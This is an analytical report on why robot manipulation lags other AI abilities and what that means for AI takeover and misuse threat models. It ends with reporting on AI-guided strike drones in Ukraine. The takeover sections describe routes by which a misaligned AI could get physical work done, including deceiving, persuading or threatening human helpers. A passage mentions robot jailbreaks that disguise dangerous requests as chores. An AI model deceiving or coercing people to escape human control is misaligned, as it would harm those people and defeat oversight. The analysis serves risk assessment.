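# How slow progress in robot manipulation affects AI takeover and misuse scenarios

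## Why robot hands matter to AI takeover and misuse

Robot manipulation is the handling of objects by machines through contact, such as grasping, inserting, turning, folding, assembling and repairing. It has improved more slowly than most other parts of artificial intelligence (AI). Software now recognises and tracks objects, and driverless taxis carry passengers in a number of cities, yet most robots that handle things work in warehouses and factories that engineers have arranged around them. This lag matters for AI safety because the field's worst scenarios, in which AI systems take power from humanity or people use AI to do great harm, usually involve physical action at some point. Somebody or something has to keep the power stations running, mix the chemicals or fire the weapon. Some of these acts need skilled hands, while others need little more than a camera, a motor and an explosive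 charge.

### Seeing, moving and handling

Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) describes a robot as combining perception of its surroundings with action in them. Action covers two abilities that have developed at very different speeds, so it helps to consider perception and each of these abilities separately.

Perception and targeting means finding, recognising and tracking an object, and steering a machine towards it. A phone camera does most of this when it keeps a running child in focus. Navigation means moving a machine from one place to another without collisions, as a robot vacuum cleaner does. Manipulation means physically handling objects, such as picking up a glass from the floor.

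*Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of robot abilities for the research group Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), explains why navigation came before manipulation. A robot can cross a room ten centimetres off course and still arrive, but a gripper ten centimetres off misses the glass or knocks it over. What a robot learns about navigation in simulation also carries over to the real world more reliably, and navigation involves no contact forces to manage. Wheels and feet do touch the ground, but that contact is easy to handle. "The floor doesn't do anything," Brian Machado, who runs the robot maker Bracket Bot, told the newsletter Understanding AI (2026).

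### Why contact is hard

Much current robot software controls position by specifying where each part of the body should be. This works in free air, but when the robot touches a surface, a small position error produces a force that depends on the arm's stiffness. A stiff arm might push with 10 newtons for every millimetre it is held away from its commanded position. If the software misjudges the height of a table by two millimetres, that arm presses down with 20 newtons, roughly the weight of two kilograms. An arm a hundred times softer would press with 0.2 newtons and do no harm. But an arm that is soft in every direction cannot write a straight line or push a plug into a socket.

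Roboticists have known how to handle this trade-off for more than forty years. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) explains the method with a robot writing on a whiteboard. Engineers program the arm to behave as if it had a spring and shock absorber attached, soft in the direction of the board and stiffer along its surface, so that the marker presses lightly but the letters come out sharp. But the engineers need to know a great deal about the robot, the task and the surroundings beforehand, and nobody can provide that information for every object in a house. For example, a real egg and a steel one may look alike but need very different grips.

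One way around the problem is to move slowly. Pulkit Agrawal, who studies robot learning at MIT, compared this to moving a chair with a car, which a driver can do precisely by creeping forward. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, told Quanta Magazine that some tasks need no fine control of force, but he did not think a useful autonomous humanoid could rely on position control alone.

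Manipulation often has tolerances too tight for a camera to check. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) writes in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. Friction depends on microscopic features of the two surfaces and changes as they slide, and both the object and the gripper deform a little under load. Soft objects deform much more. A wooden block lies on one of its six sides, whereas a towel can crumple in countless ways and changes shape as soon as something lifts a corner. A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each respond differently to the same lift.

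People cope with all this largely by touch. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* gives the example of reaching into a crammed gym bag and finding one shirt without looking. Roboticist Rodney Brooks's essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after the laboratory has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long, even though she can still see and still feel the forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand. The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

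Brooks also argues that speech recognition and image labelling succeeded partly because engineers had spent decades working out how to capture, store and replay sound and pictures for human ears and eyes. No such technology exists for touch, so a robot that learns from video of human hands never receives the touch signals those hands were using. The match experiment does not settle whether a machine needs those signals, though. The woman had learned to light matches with fingers that could feel, and she still lit one eventually when they were numb. A system trained without touch from the start might find other methods.

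The shortage of recorded experience goes beyond touch. Language models learn from text that people already wrote for other reasons, and robots have no comparable source of data. According to Stanford University, a typical language model trains on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), while robot datasets contain at most a million or so episodes, each a record of one attempt at one task. An episode holds much more information than a token, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Goldberg calculates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data of a large vision-language model, while the largest robot dataset reported by August 2025 held about one year of data.

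Online video and simulation both fall short as substitutes for training data from real robots. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but it is extremely hard to recover exactly how fingers move in three dimensions from flat images. Simulation is cheap and works well for robots that fly or walk, but it is notoriously unreliable for manipulation, because small errors about friction and deformation produce movements that look right on screen and fail on real objects. Engineers therefore cannot yet train a robot hand largely in software, as they can a flying robot.

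Goldberg extrapolated that, at the current rate of data collection, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years. He did not believe this himself, and it assumes both that the rate stays fixed and that robots need as much data as language models. The rate has not stayed fixed. In April 2026 Generalist, the robotics company behind *GEN-1*, reported more than half a million hours of recordings from people wearing low-cost devices during physical activities, equal to about 57 years of continuous recording. These data come from humans rather than robots, so the two counts are not strictly comparable, but collection is no longer limited to the pace of people steering robots by remote control.

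Specialists disagree about what is still missing, and the answer affects how long any delay might last. Russ Tedrake of MIT told Quanta Magazine that existing hardware is exceptional, since a person steering it remotely can do remarkable things with it. If so, the problem is mostly control, and better software could in principle improve existing robots. Frank Park, who wrote a standard robotics textbook, thinks the dominant type of robot model is "just all wrong" and wants systems that learn force and acceleration from the ground up. Brooks expects that humanoids will need better touch sensing than any laboratory has yet built. New sensors have to be designed, manufactured and installed, which takes longer than a software update.

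### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. This became known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that evolution has refined seeing and moving in animals over a vast span of time, while humans took up abstract reasoning only recently, so reasoning feels hard to people without being intrinsically hard.

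Moravec's paradox is weak as a law about AI. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested it, and he suspects a selection effect. Plenty of tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as tic-tac-toe, and plenty are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, but researchers seldom discuss either kind. They discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, and a sample of only those tasks will always show an inverse relation between human and machine difficulty. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning transformed object recognition around 2012 and people stopped citing it.

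Moravec's paradox now covers less than it originally did. Of the two skills he named, machines have largely mastered perception and much of mobility, though stairs and doors still give walking robots trouble. Handling objects remains difficult. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes AI agents as near human performance on ordinary computer tasks, while robots still fail at most household ones. The paradox gives no reason to expect this gap to last. Narayanan warns against "false comfort" about robotics because a breakthrough could come as suddenly as it did in vision.

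### Takeover and misuse

In this report, AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. It is one form of what policy documents call loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses that phrase for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases where humans passively cede control. A society that gradually and willingly handed its decisions to machines would have lost control, but this would not count as a takeover because it would not be against human wishes.

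Misuse means people using AI to cause serious harm or seize power. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes misuse from misalignment, in which the AI system itself pursues the wrong ends, and from mistakes and structural risks. In *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that an AI system powerful enough to dominate humanity threatens a takeover if its goals differ from its makers'. They add that if the system follows instructions, whoever gives them could use it to subjugate everyone else.

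Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung define artificial general intelligence (AGI) by cognitive abilities alone, such as reasoning, planning and research, so an AGI need not have a body. They regard the dangers of takeover and misuse as especially pronounced with robots but not dependent on them. A person who misuses AI can do physical work themselves and may have followers who can help, whereas an AI system acting against everyone needs some way to get physical work done.

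### Three routes to physical action

An AI system can act through robots, meaning here machines that can handle a range of objects, without commanding every motor itself. When Anthropic tested general AI models at controlling robots, it let them work at several levels. They could set motor torques directly, write controller code, train a controller by trial and error, or give high-level instructions to a separate neural network that turned them into joint movements. A model that only gives high-level instructions does not need dexterity itself, but the robot's software does, and that software still has to handle the difficulties of physical contact with objects.

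An AI can also act through networked machines. Robotaxis, delivery drones and warehouse vehicles are already in service, and Rivière and Denain count thousands of self-driving haul trucks in remote mines. Each machine does only one kind of work, so whoever gains access to a haul truck, by permission or by hacking, can use it to move ore but not to change its tyres.

The remaining route is AI-directed human labour, in which an AI system pays, persuades, deceives or threatens people and tells them what to do. This gives the system full human dexterity at once, but the people can refuse, make mistakes or go to the police. A system that relies on people for repairs also has to keep them, which is why much of the dispute over self-sufficient AI (machines that could maintain and expand themselves with all humans gone) is about robots. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect AGI to use humans or remote-controlled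 machines such as drones until capable robots exist.

### The claim in two parts

Physical autonomy is an AI system's ability to do physical work through machines, without human labour. Narrow lethal autonomy is a weapon's ability to find and strike a target by itself, without general physical skill. Such an attack drone relies on perception, targeting and navigation. It makes contact with its target once, and neither has to stay intact, so hardly any of the difficulties of handling eggs and towels apply. Armies have a strong reason to want this ability because jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator. Stanford University lists autonomous target recognition among the remedies.

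The later cases test the claim that weak manipulation delays scenarios that need physical autonomy but does not delay narrow lethal autonomy. Delay means that AI systems would already be capable enough in planning, hacking or persuasion but still have to wait for machines that can do the physical work.

Robots that could do long, unfamiliar jobs in places they had never trained in, such as finding and replacing a failed pump in an old factory, would count heavily against the part about physical autonomy. Progress in that direction is fast. In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described a model that attempts a new task after a single demonstration, though according to Understanding AI the most impressive demonstrations still involve tasks that take a person minutes rather than hours. This part would also be weaker if engineers could rebuild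 mines, factories and power stations around crude grippers, as they have done with warehouses, because general dexterity would then matter much less. Evidence that something else, such as the time needed to manufacture robots in large numbers, would hold AI systems back just as long however good their hands were would also count against it.

The claim that weak robot manipulation delays some takeover scenarios could be true and still offer almost no reassurance. If every serious route to takeover relies on computer networks and human helpers rather than robots, an AI system would have no need to attempt the scenarios that weak manipulation delays.

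People assemble drones, charge their batteries, fit explosives and repair the drones that return. If this labour limited even a short attack by weapons that choose their own targets, slow progress in robot manipulation would hold back narrow lethal autonomy after all. If those weapons instead performed poorly against camouflage, decoys or bad weather, that would mean perception was delaying them, and better robot hands would not speed up their development.

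## What robots could and could not do in 2026

How much poor robot manipulation would limit an AI system depends on which jobs robots can already do on their own. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain examined 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. They counted only robots that perceive, decide and act without human control. This excludes most industrial robots, such as an arm that follows a script to weld the same joint on thousands of car frames. For each task, they assessed the best robot of any shape on its success rate, speed, cost, and whether its skill carried over to new places and objects.

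### Fourteen tasks and five grades

Rivière and Denain sorted the tasks into five grades, from fragments in a laboratory to proven commercial use.

| Grade | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task work, even in controlled settings | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills work, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
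| Validated in lab | Most of the required skills work fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Real use within a limited area or scope | Transporting a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Picking and placing warehouse items; navigating underwater |

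All three navigation tasks are in the top two grades, but only one of the eleven object-handling tasks is. Small errors matter less in navigation, so robots that only have to get somewhere now operate outside prepared spaces. Uber Eats had run wheeled delivery robots in parts of Japan for nearly two years by the time of the survey, although such robots occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road. Underwater vehicles inspect pipes and cables commercially. Short battery life is a common weakness of these machines. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a charge, as do long-endurance drones in the air and under water.

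The only handling task that robots do in production is picking up warehouse items and moving them to another container. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robot arm, takes goods from storage pods and stows them in compartments, adjusting its grip for anything from a book to a bag of Skittles. Roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain estimated that such deployments are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. Much of this reliability comes from the setting, since Vulcan works in an area that people stay out of, hardly moves from its place, and calls for a person when it cannot handle an item.

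Robots' reliability at folding laundry falls quickly as the items become more varied. A DYNA Robotics robot ran for 24 hours without human intervention and folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate. Physical Intelligence, a company that builds robot foundation models, reports 95% on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder garments such as jeans. The company also tested its robots on a set of "Olympic" events, which a roboticist had devised as hard tests for the field and which included unlocking a door with a key. The robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average.

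Robots can barely assemble furniture. The closest attempt Rivière and Denain found was a robot at Berkeley that holds planks in position while a person drives all the screws. It works with only one type of plank, and the last plank has special handles, presumably because the robot could not grip it otherwise.

Whether robots could do a task depended on how much it varied as well as on how difficult the contact was. The Chinese battery maker CATL had humanoid robots plugging connectors into battery packs, and said that they succeeded 99% of the time at human speed. The connectors sit on flexible cables that twist and sag, which roboticists consider very difficult to handle. But on a battery line, the same connector is in the same place all day. Wiring a desktop computer means routing several different cables through a cramped case that the robot can barely see into, and no robot had attempted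 the full job.

*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Stanford's latest AI Index found robots fail about 88% of household tasks. A robot can still fold 95% of T-shirts correctly if engineers have trained it for folding, but nobody has made a comparable effort for many other household jobs.

### From pictures to movements

Most of the handling results in the survey come from robot foundation models. Engineers first train such a model on broad data, such as web images, video, simulation or recordings of robots at work. They then train it further on a particular job, which is called fine-tuning. The older approach was to train a separate program from scratch for each task. When the Toyota Research Institute compared the two approaches over 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones, the pretrained model matched or beat the single-task programs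 on nearly all tasks.

One widely used design is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. *CLIFT* (2026) describes adapting a Google DeepMind model to a humanoid, the Unitree G1, with one ordinary and one wide-angle camera in its head. The model receives the instruction, an image from each camera, and the robot's posture, including the angles of its arm joints, the lean of its torso and the height of its body. It then computes the next 1.6 seconds of movement as target angles for the arms and hands and a speed and heading for the legs. A separate controller, which learned by trial and error, converts these targets into commands for every joint and keeps the robot upright. After 1.6 seconds, the model takes in new images and plans the next stretch of movement.

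A person who feels a glass slipping tightens their grip in well under 1.6 seconds, but this model does not revise its plan until the 1.6-second stretch is finished. It is therefore suited to tasks in which little can go wrong between one observation and the next.

A VLA also has no good way to keep track of a long job, so Google DeepMind pairs its VLA with a second model. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), this second model observes the room, works out the steps, gives them to the VLA one at a time and tries again when a step fails. Together, the two models can handle jobs that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

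General-purpose AI models can also supervise a VLA. Anthropic found that general models were far better at manipulation when they used a VLA than when they controlled the robot directly. But older models interfered so much that they cancelled most of the VLA's benefit, and even the best recent ones did slightly worse with the VLA than the VLA did alone. The strongest models did help on tasks that the VLA could not do by itself. At least for now, even an AI system that plans brilliantly would therefore depend on how well its movement model was trained.

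### Why transfer is the bottleneck

Transfer means success on objects, places or tasks that were not in a robot's training. Rivière and Denain consider it the main obstacle between demonstration and deployment, ahead of speed. Robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, but they can make up some of the difference by working longer hours. A robot that takes four times as long and runs for 20 hours a day does five hours of human work. Longer hours do not help a robot unlock a new door if it can unlock only the one it practised on.

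Physical Intelligence's demonstration of a robot using a key may have been of that kind. The robot oriented the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those particular locks. Small changes to a task can also lower a robot's success rate, even with more training data. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot an easy version of lacing a shoe, and it succeeded 70% of the time. For a messier version, the company used 3,000 demonstrations and the robot succeeded 40% of the time.

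The best evidence that robots' skills transfer to new settings comes from tidying and laundry. Physical Intelligence trained its π0.5 model on data from about 104 homes. In unfamiliar homes, it performed nearly as well as a model that had trained in those homes, though it often failed on the first try. A later version, π0.6, folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. A new kitchen may be easier for a robot to handle than a familiar one in an unusual state, such as with an almost full dishwasher or dried food on the plates. Rivière and Denain found no tests of such unusual states.

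Moving a skill from one robot body to another now takes much less data. Parada reports that a compact version of Gemini Robotics 2, which runs on the robot itself, adapts to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. An AI system with access to different kinds of robots would not have to learn each skill from scratch for every kind, although somebody would still have to produce the examples.

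Factories can manage without much transfer because engineers can keep the surroundings constant. Rivière and Denain report one view that manufacturing has already settled on narrow machines for specialised steps and people for the thinking, so better robot hands would add little. The opposing view is that general robots would open automation to small firms that cannot afford a custom assembly line. For takeover scenarios, repair matters at least as much as production, and it depends heavily on transfer because nobody can train a robot in advance on every way a machine might break.

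### What the benchmarks measure

Companies choose which of their results to publish, so university groups have built common tests. *DexVerse* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presented 100 simulated tasks for robot arms with human-like hands. Its main comparison tested four methods on 19 of these tasks. Each method learned from the same 950 demonstrations, 50 for each task, which people recorded by moving their own hands while wearing a virtual-reality headset. Each method then attempted each task 50 times.

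Two of the methods, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and the open-source OpenVLA, were VLAs with internet-scale pretraining. The other two, Diffusion Policy and 3D Diffusion Policy, learned only from the demonstrations. π0.5 and 3D Diffusion Policy had the highest average success rate, at 34%, followed by Diffusion Policy at 32% and OpenVLA at 19%. Internet-scale pretraining gave no advantage here, in contrast to Toyota's result. Yao and colleagues suggest that such pretraining teaches a model to recognise things but not to control a hand with many joints, because the robots in the pretraining data had much simpler grippers.

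Success rates varied widely by task. With π0.5, the robot lifted a carton with both hands in every attempt, and all four methods opened a stapler at least 84% of the time. None of them ever worked the slide of a utility knife or pushed a T-shaped block into position. Different methods also did well on different tasks, but picking the best method for each task after seeing the results would raise the average only to about 46%.

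DexVerse scores are more reliable for comparing methods under identical conditions, and for identifying tasks that all of them fail, than for predicting how often a physical robot would succeed. Simulated contact is unreliable, so a method that scores 34% in DexVerse could do better or worse on a physical robot. Each task also had only fifty demonstrations, while one company used thousands for a shoelace task. Yao and colleagues left tests on physical robots for later work.

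*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined 42 simulated tasks with 18 physical ones and connected 30 robot models to the system. The simulated tasks target different weaknesses. In one, an object disappears along a conveyor belt, and the robot has to remember it and later pick out a matching one. Others require inserting tubes into narrow holes or working on a table with up to 25 irrelevant objects.

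Most robot results are difficult to compare because a lamp or a camera in a slightly different place can change the outcome. For the physical half of RoboDojo, Chen and colleagues therefore fixed the positions of robots, cameras and lights. Before each attempt, an evaluator lays a transparent image of the intended scene over the live camera picture and moves the objects until they match. Three people then score each recording under a double-blind protocol. The physical tasks deliberately differ from the simulated ones, so the results can't be used to convert a simulated score directly into a real one.

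Each model gets ten attempts at each physical task, which is sensible given the labour involved but a small sample. A robot that succeeds nine times out of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to more than 99%. Demonstrating a 99.9% success rate with reasonable confidence would take roughly 3,000 attempts without a failure, and someone would have to reset the task after each one. Laboratory benchmarks can therefore distinguish a bad robot from a decent one, but evidence of very high reliability has to come from long commercial use.

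*What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* gives this need to reset the scene as one reason why robot evaluation costs so much more than testing a language model. It also describes early signs of gaming in RoboArena, another test on physical robots, which relies on volunteers to compare pairs of models. Some teams signed up as evaluators but often left their assigned evaluations unfinished. RoboDojo tries to prevent manipulation of its rankings by running extra checks on hidden layouts and requiring teams to release their models, code and videos before their results count as verified.

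### Hands and touch

Designers of robot hands have to trade off strength, reliability and cost. A hand with many joints needs many motors. Motors small enough to fit inside the fingers tend to be weak and to overheat under load. Larger motors can sit in the forearm and pull the fingers with cables, much as human muscles pull on tendons, but the cables stretch and wear out. Stronger materials and more sensors make the hand more expensive, and it takes frequent impacts in use. A two-fingered gripper avoids most of these problems because it has few moving parts and can use a strong, simple motor.

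Google DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2 on one robot with five-fingered hands and another with two-fingered grippers, and humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists the results. The first robot unscrewed a light bulb on 92% of attempts but screwed one in on only 36%. It tied a trash bag on 44% of attempts, sealed a ziplock bag on 40% and completed a dustpan task on 32%. The second robot had a success rate of 74% on general picking and placing, 79% on sorting tools into kits and 90% on precise insertion.

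The light bulb comparison is the most informative of these because the same robot used the same hand to unscrew the bulb and to screw it in. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* attributes the gap to the motion, because unscrewing tolerates imprecise movement while screwing in requires the hand to keep the bulb aligned as it applies torque. The comparison between hands and grippers is weaker evidence because inserting a part and sealing a plastic bag are different tasks, and the gripper might also have failed to seal the bag.

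It is still unclear how much touch sensing would help. Yao and colleagues attribute the failures on tight-tolerance tasks in DexVerse partly to the absence of force feedback. But Physical Intelligence's robots have no force sensors, and the man who devised the "Olympic" events had expected using a key and spreading peanut butter to require them. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, he says he "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. More demonstrations were enough for the robots to complete the tasks, but not quickly or reliably. The robot with the key took about five times as long as a person, and the average success rate of 52% is far below what a user would accept. Cameras can evidently replace touch some of the time, but nobody has shown that they can do so with 99.9% reliability.

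Software can also make up for some damage. SkildAI, another robotics company, has a control model that adapts in real time when a motor jams or a limb breaks. This keeps a damaged robot going for a while, but somebody still has to repair it.

### How to read a robot demonstration

Much of the public evidence about robots consists of company videos, which often leave out important facts, such as whether a person is steering the robot remotely. 1X's household robot Neo has watered plants on video, but Rivière and Denain did not think it was acting autonomously. Remote help can also be occasional. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but that many unusual situations required a remote operator.

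An edited clip of one successful attempt doesn't show whether it was the robot's first try or its thirtieth. Rivière and Denain therefore gave weight to an hour of unedited footage from Figure, in which a humanoid sorted packages on a conveyor belt with a claimed accuracy of 95%. Over the hour, the robot was about four times slower than an average worker, and it sometimes visibly struggled before recovering.

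Companies often speed up footage of their robots, by up to ten times in some bedroom-tidying videos. Stated speeds also need checking. The report on DYNA's napkin-folding robot gives its speed as roughly 60% of a human's, but the robot folded 850 napkins in 24 hours, or about one every 100 seconds. If both figures are right, a person would take a full minute to fold each napkin.

People can do a large part of a task before a demonstration video begins. In videos of the cooking robot Zippy, people had already peeled and cut the ingredients. Tesla's Optimus picked up a trash bag and dropped it into an outdoor bin, but it did not take the bag out of an indoor bin, tie it shut or carry it anywhere. Someone may also have put the objects back in the same spot between attempts. If so, the video shows a robot repeating a movement, which is little evidence of how it would cope with a bag that had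 fallen over.

### Twenty steps in a row

A success rate that sounds high for one action can be far too low for a long job. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, a job of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Success per step | 20 steps in a row | 200 steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 82% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 98% |

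Replacing a pump might involve finding the right valve, closing it, loosening eight bolts and lifting out the old pump before installing the new one, so 20 steps is a modest estimate. A robot that completes each step 95% of the time, the rate of a good T-shirt folder, would finish the job about one time in three. At 99.9% per step, it would nearly always finish.

A robot that can retry failed steps is much more likely to finish a long task. If each try succeeds 95% of the time and the robot gets only one try per step, its chance of completing a 20-step task is 36%. Suppose instead that it notices every failed step, that the failure does no damage, and that it gets one more try. A step then fails only if both tries fail, which happens about once in 400 steps, and the chance of completing the task rises to 95% with no improvement in the underlying skill. If only half of the failures allow a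 second try, because the others go unnoticed or break something, the chance is about 59%.

This is why detecting a failed step may matter as much as having better fingers. It also explains some of the pattern in the survey. A robot that drops a towel can pick it up again. Cooking is harder partly because it depends on timing, so many errors, such as burning an omelette, can't be undone.

The steps of a real task are not independent. A robot that misjudges one rusty bolt will probably misjudge the next seven, in which case retrying achieves little. But if a robot loosens the first bolt, it has shown that its grip and tool are right for the others.

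When a robot in a current deployment fails, a person usually steps in. Vulcan requests help with items it cannot handle, and if such arms succeed 99.9% of the time, one worker can look after many of them. An AI system that still had human helpers could run robots in the same way. A self-sufficient AI's robots would have to resolve the remaining 0.1% of cases themselves, including failures of other robots.

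### The second half of 2026

Some of the February figures went out of date quickly. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's next VLA on 10 November 2026, little more than three months after its predecessor. The company tested it on more than 200 tasks. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026), a Chinese report on the launch, gives success rates for individual tasks before and after. Closing the lid of a toolbox went from 0% to 93%, untying a ribbon bow from 0% to 70%, and picking up pastries with tongs from 5% to 100%. Folding trousers improved from 0% to only 40%.

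Across task types, success rates rose by 30% to 100% over the earlier model, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. A 50% increase would raise a 40% success rate to 60%, which is still far below what a 20-step job requires.

Google DeepMind also took the model into a Mercedes-Benz factory, where the humanoid Apollo 2 picked specified parts from full bins and placed them in the right trays for the cars on the line, succeeding 96% of the time. The chief executive of Apptronik, which makes the robot, said performance had dropped only slightly in the move to the real production line, after a few weeks of additional training. This is good evidence of transfer to a new place, but the transfer was limited because the task stayed the same. The robot gets one part in 25 wrong, compared with fewer than one in 100 for the warehouse systems in the February survey.

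Robots may now deserve a higher grade for inserting small objects than they got in the February survey. Google DeepMind's success rate for precise insertion with grippers is 90%, compared with 83% for the most reliable robot that the survey listed under that task, a ByteDance machine that threads laces through eyelets. But the two companies tested different objects, and to meet the survey's definition a robot must also insert keys, cards or other items that it has not trained on. Generalist's August model is more relevant to how well skills transfer, because it attempts a new task after one demonstration, but attempting a task is much easier than succeeding reliably. None of these results shows a robot finishing a piece of flat-pack furniture, fully wiring a computer or cooking a meal from raw ingredients.

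Chinese companies released many new manipulation models in 2026, including Galaxea's G0.5 and Alibaba's Qwen-RobotManip. In their July review of the field, which mentions both, Chen and colleagues write that the newest models transfer better across tasks and robot bodies. They judge that existing models still have limited robustness outside the controlled conditions they were trained in.

A person can misuse a robot that follows spoken or written instructions by disguising a dangerous request as an ordinary chore. Google DeepMind released a public test of resistance to such requests alongside the new VLA. Its general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of these attempts, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). The supervising model in Gemini Robotics 2 had resisted 82%, as 智东西 reports. These rates measure how the reasoning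 model responds to an instruction, and its resistance offers no protection against someone who controls the robot's software and can remove that model.

Gemini 4 Argon also helped to build the new VLA. It turns pictures of a real scene into a realistic simulation and generates thousands of variations for the robot to practise in. It also watches videos of failed attempts, suggests what went wrong, and tests possible fixes in simulation and on physical robots. Training still uses human demonstrations, and simulated contact is still imperfect. But two of the main reasons manipulation has lagged are that robot data is scarce and diagnosing failures is slow, and general AI models have started to reduce both problems. Progress in software could therefore shorten the delay caused by weak robot hands, and estimates of that delay based on the pace of robotics before 2026 are probably too long.

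## AI-guided strike drones in the war in Ukraine

In 2026, attack drones were in constant use along the front of about 800 miles in the war between Russia and Ukraine, while robots that handle objects still worked mostly in laboratories, trials and prepared workplaces. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, attributed 70–80% of the war's battlefield casualties to attack drones. Human pilots flew most of these drones all the way to the target, but a growing number carried software that took over near the end of the flight. In August 2026, Ukrainian officials reported that a Russian drone that killed three civilians had been flying without a pilot. The war is therefore the best available evidence on whether narrow lethal autonomy can arrive before dexterous robots.

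### What terminal guidance does

Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone through the last stretch of its flight to the target. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test by a Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, in a field outside Kyiv. A pilot flew a small quadcopter without explosives by remote control until its camera showed the target, a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. He selected the car and let go of the control stick after a red flash showed that the software had locked on. For roughly the last 500 metres, the onboard computer tracked the car through the camera and corrected the drone's course.

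Armies want AI guidance mainly because of jamming. Pilots steer most small drones over a radio link, and a jammer drowns out the link by broadcasting strong noise on the same frequencies. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes jammers that protect the few hundred metres around valuable equipment. A pilot therefore tends to lose control during the final approach, when steering matters most. With AI guidance, a drone that has already locked on to its target can finish the approach without the link.

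In 2025, a Ukrainian drone attacking autonomously reached a warehouse near the occupied village of Borysivka after jammers had stopped two ordinary quadcopters flown by another pilot. C. J. Chivers's report for The New York Times Magazine (2025) describes the attack by a pilot and his navigator on the building, where a Russian drone team had moved in. They used a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The two men checked the building against a map and switched the drone to autonomous attack. It lost contact with them on the way down but kept going and exploded against an outside wall.

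Terminal guidance also helps when nobody is jamming the signal. Hills and buildings can block radio, and CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds on the link. A drone flying at 70 miles an hour covers 60 to 90 metres in that time, so a pilot chasing a lorry may be steering by an outdated picture. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable avoid jamming but still need a pilot.

Drones on longer flights also need a way to navigate without satellite positioning, because both sides jam it. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) cites the Ukrainian defence ministry's explanation that cameras on the drone capture roads, rivers and the shape of the land, and software matches these images with stored satellite images to work out the drone's position.

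In all these cases a person has chosen the target. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets by itself once somebody has activated it, so terminal guidance alone does not meet the definition. Chivers reports that the Bumblebee's software already draws green squares around soldiers, bunkers and vehicles in the video, often before the pilot has noticed them. If its makers removed the need for the pilot's approval, a weapon with software like this could attack whatever it had marked. That would not require a new invention, though the weapon might be unreliable or unlawful.

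### From a small share to mass use

In late 2024 Ukraine was using dozens of domestically made AI systems to guide drones to their targets, but only on a small proportion of its fleet, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*. According to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones in total, so the AI models made up about 0.5%.

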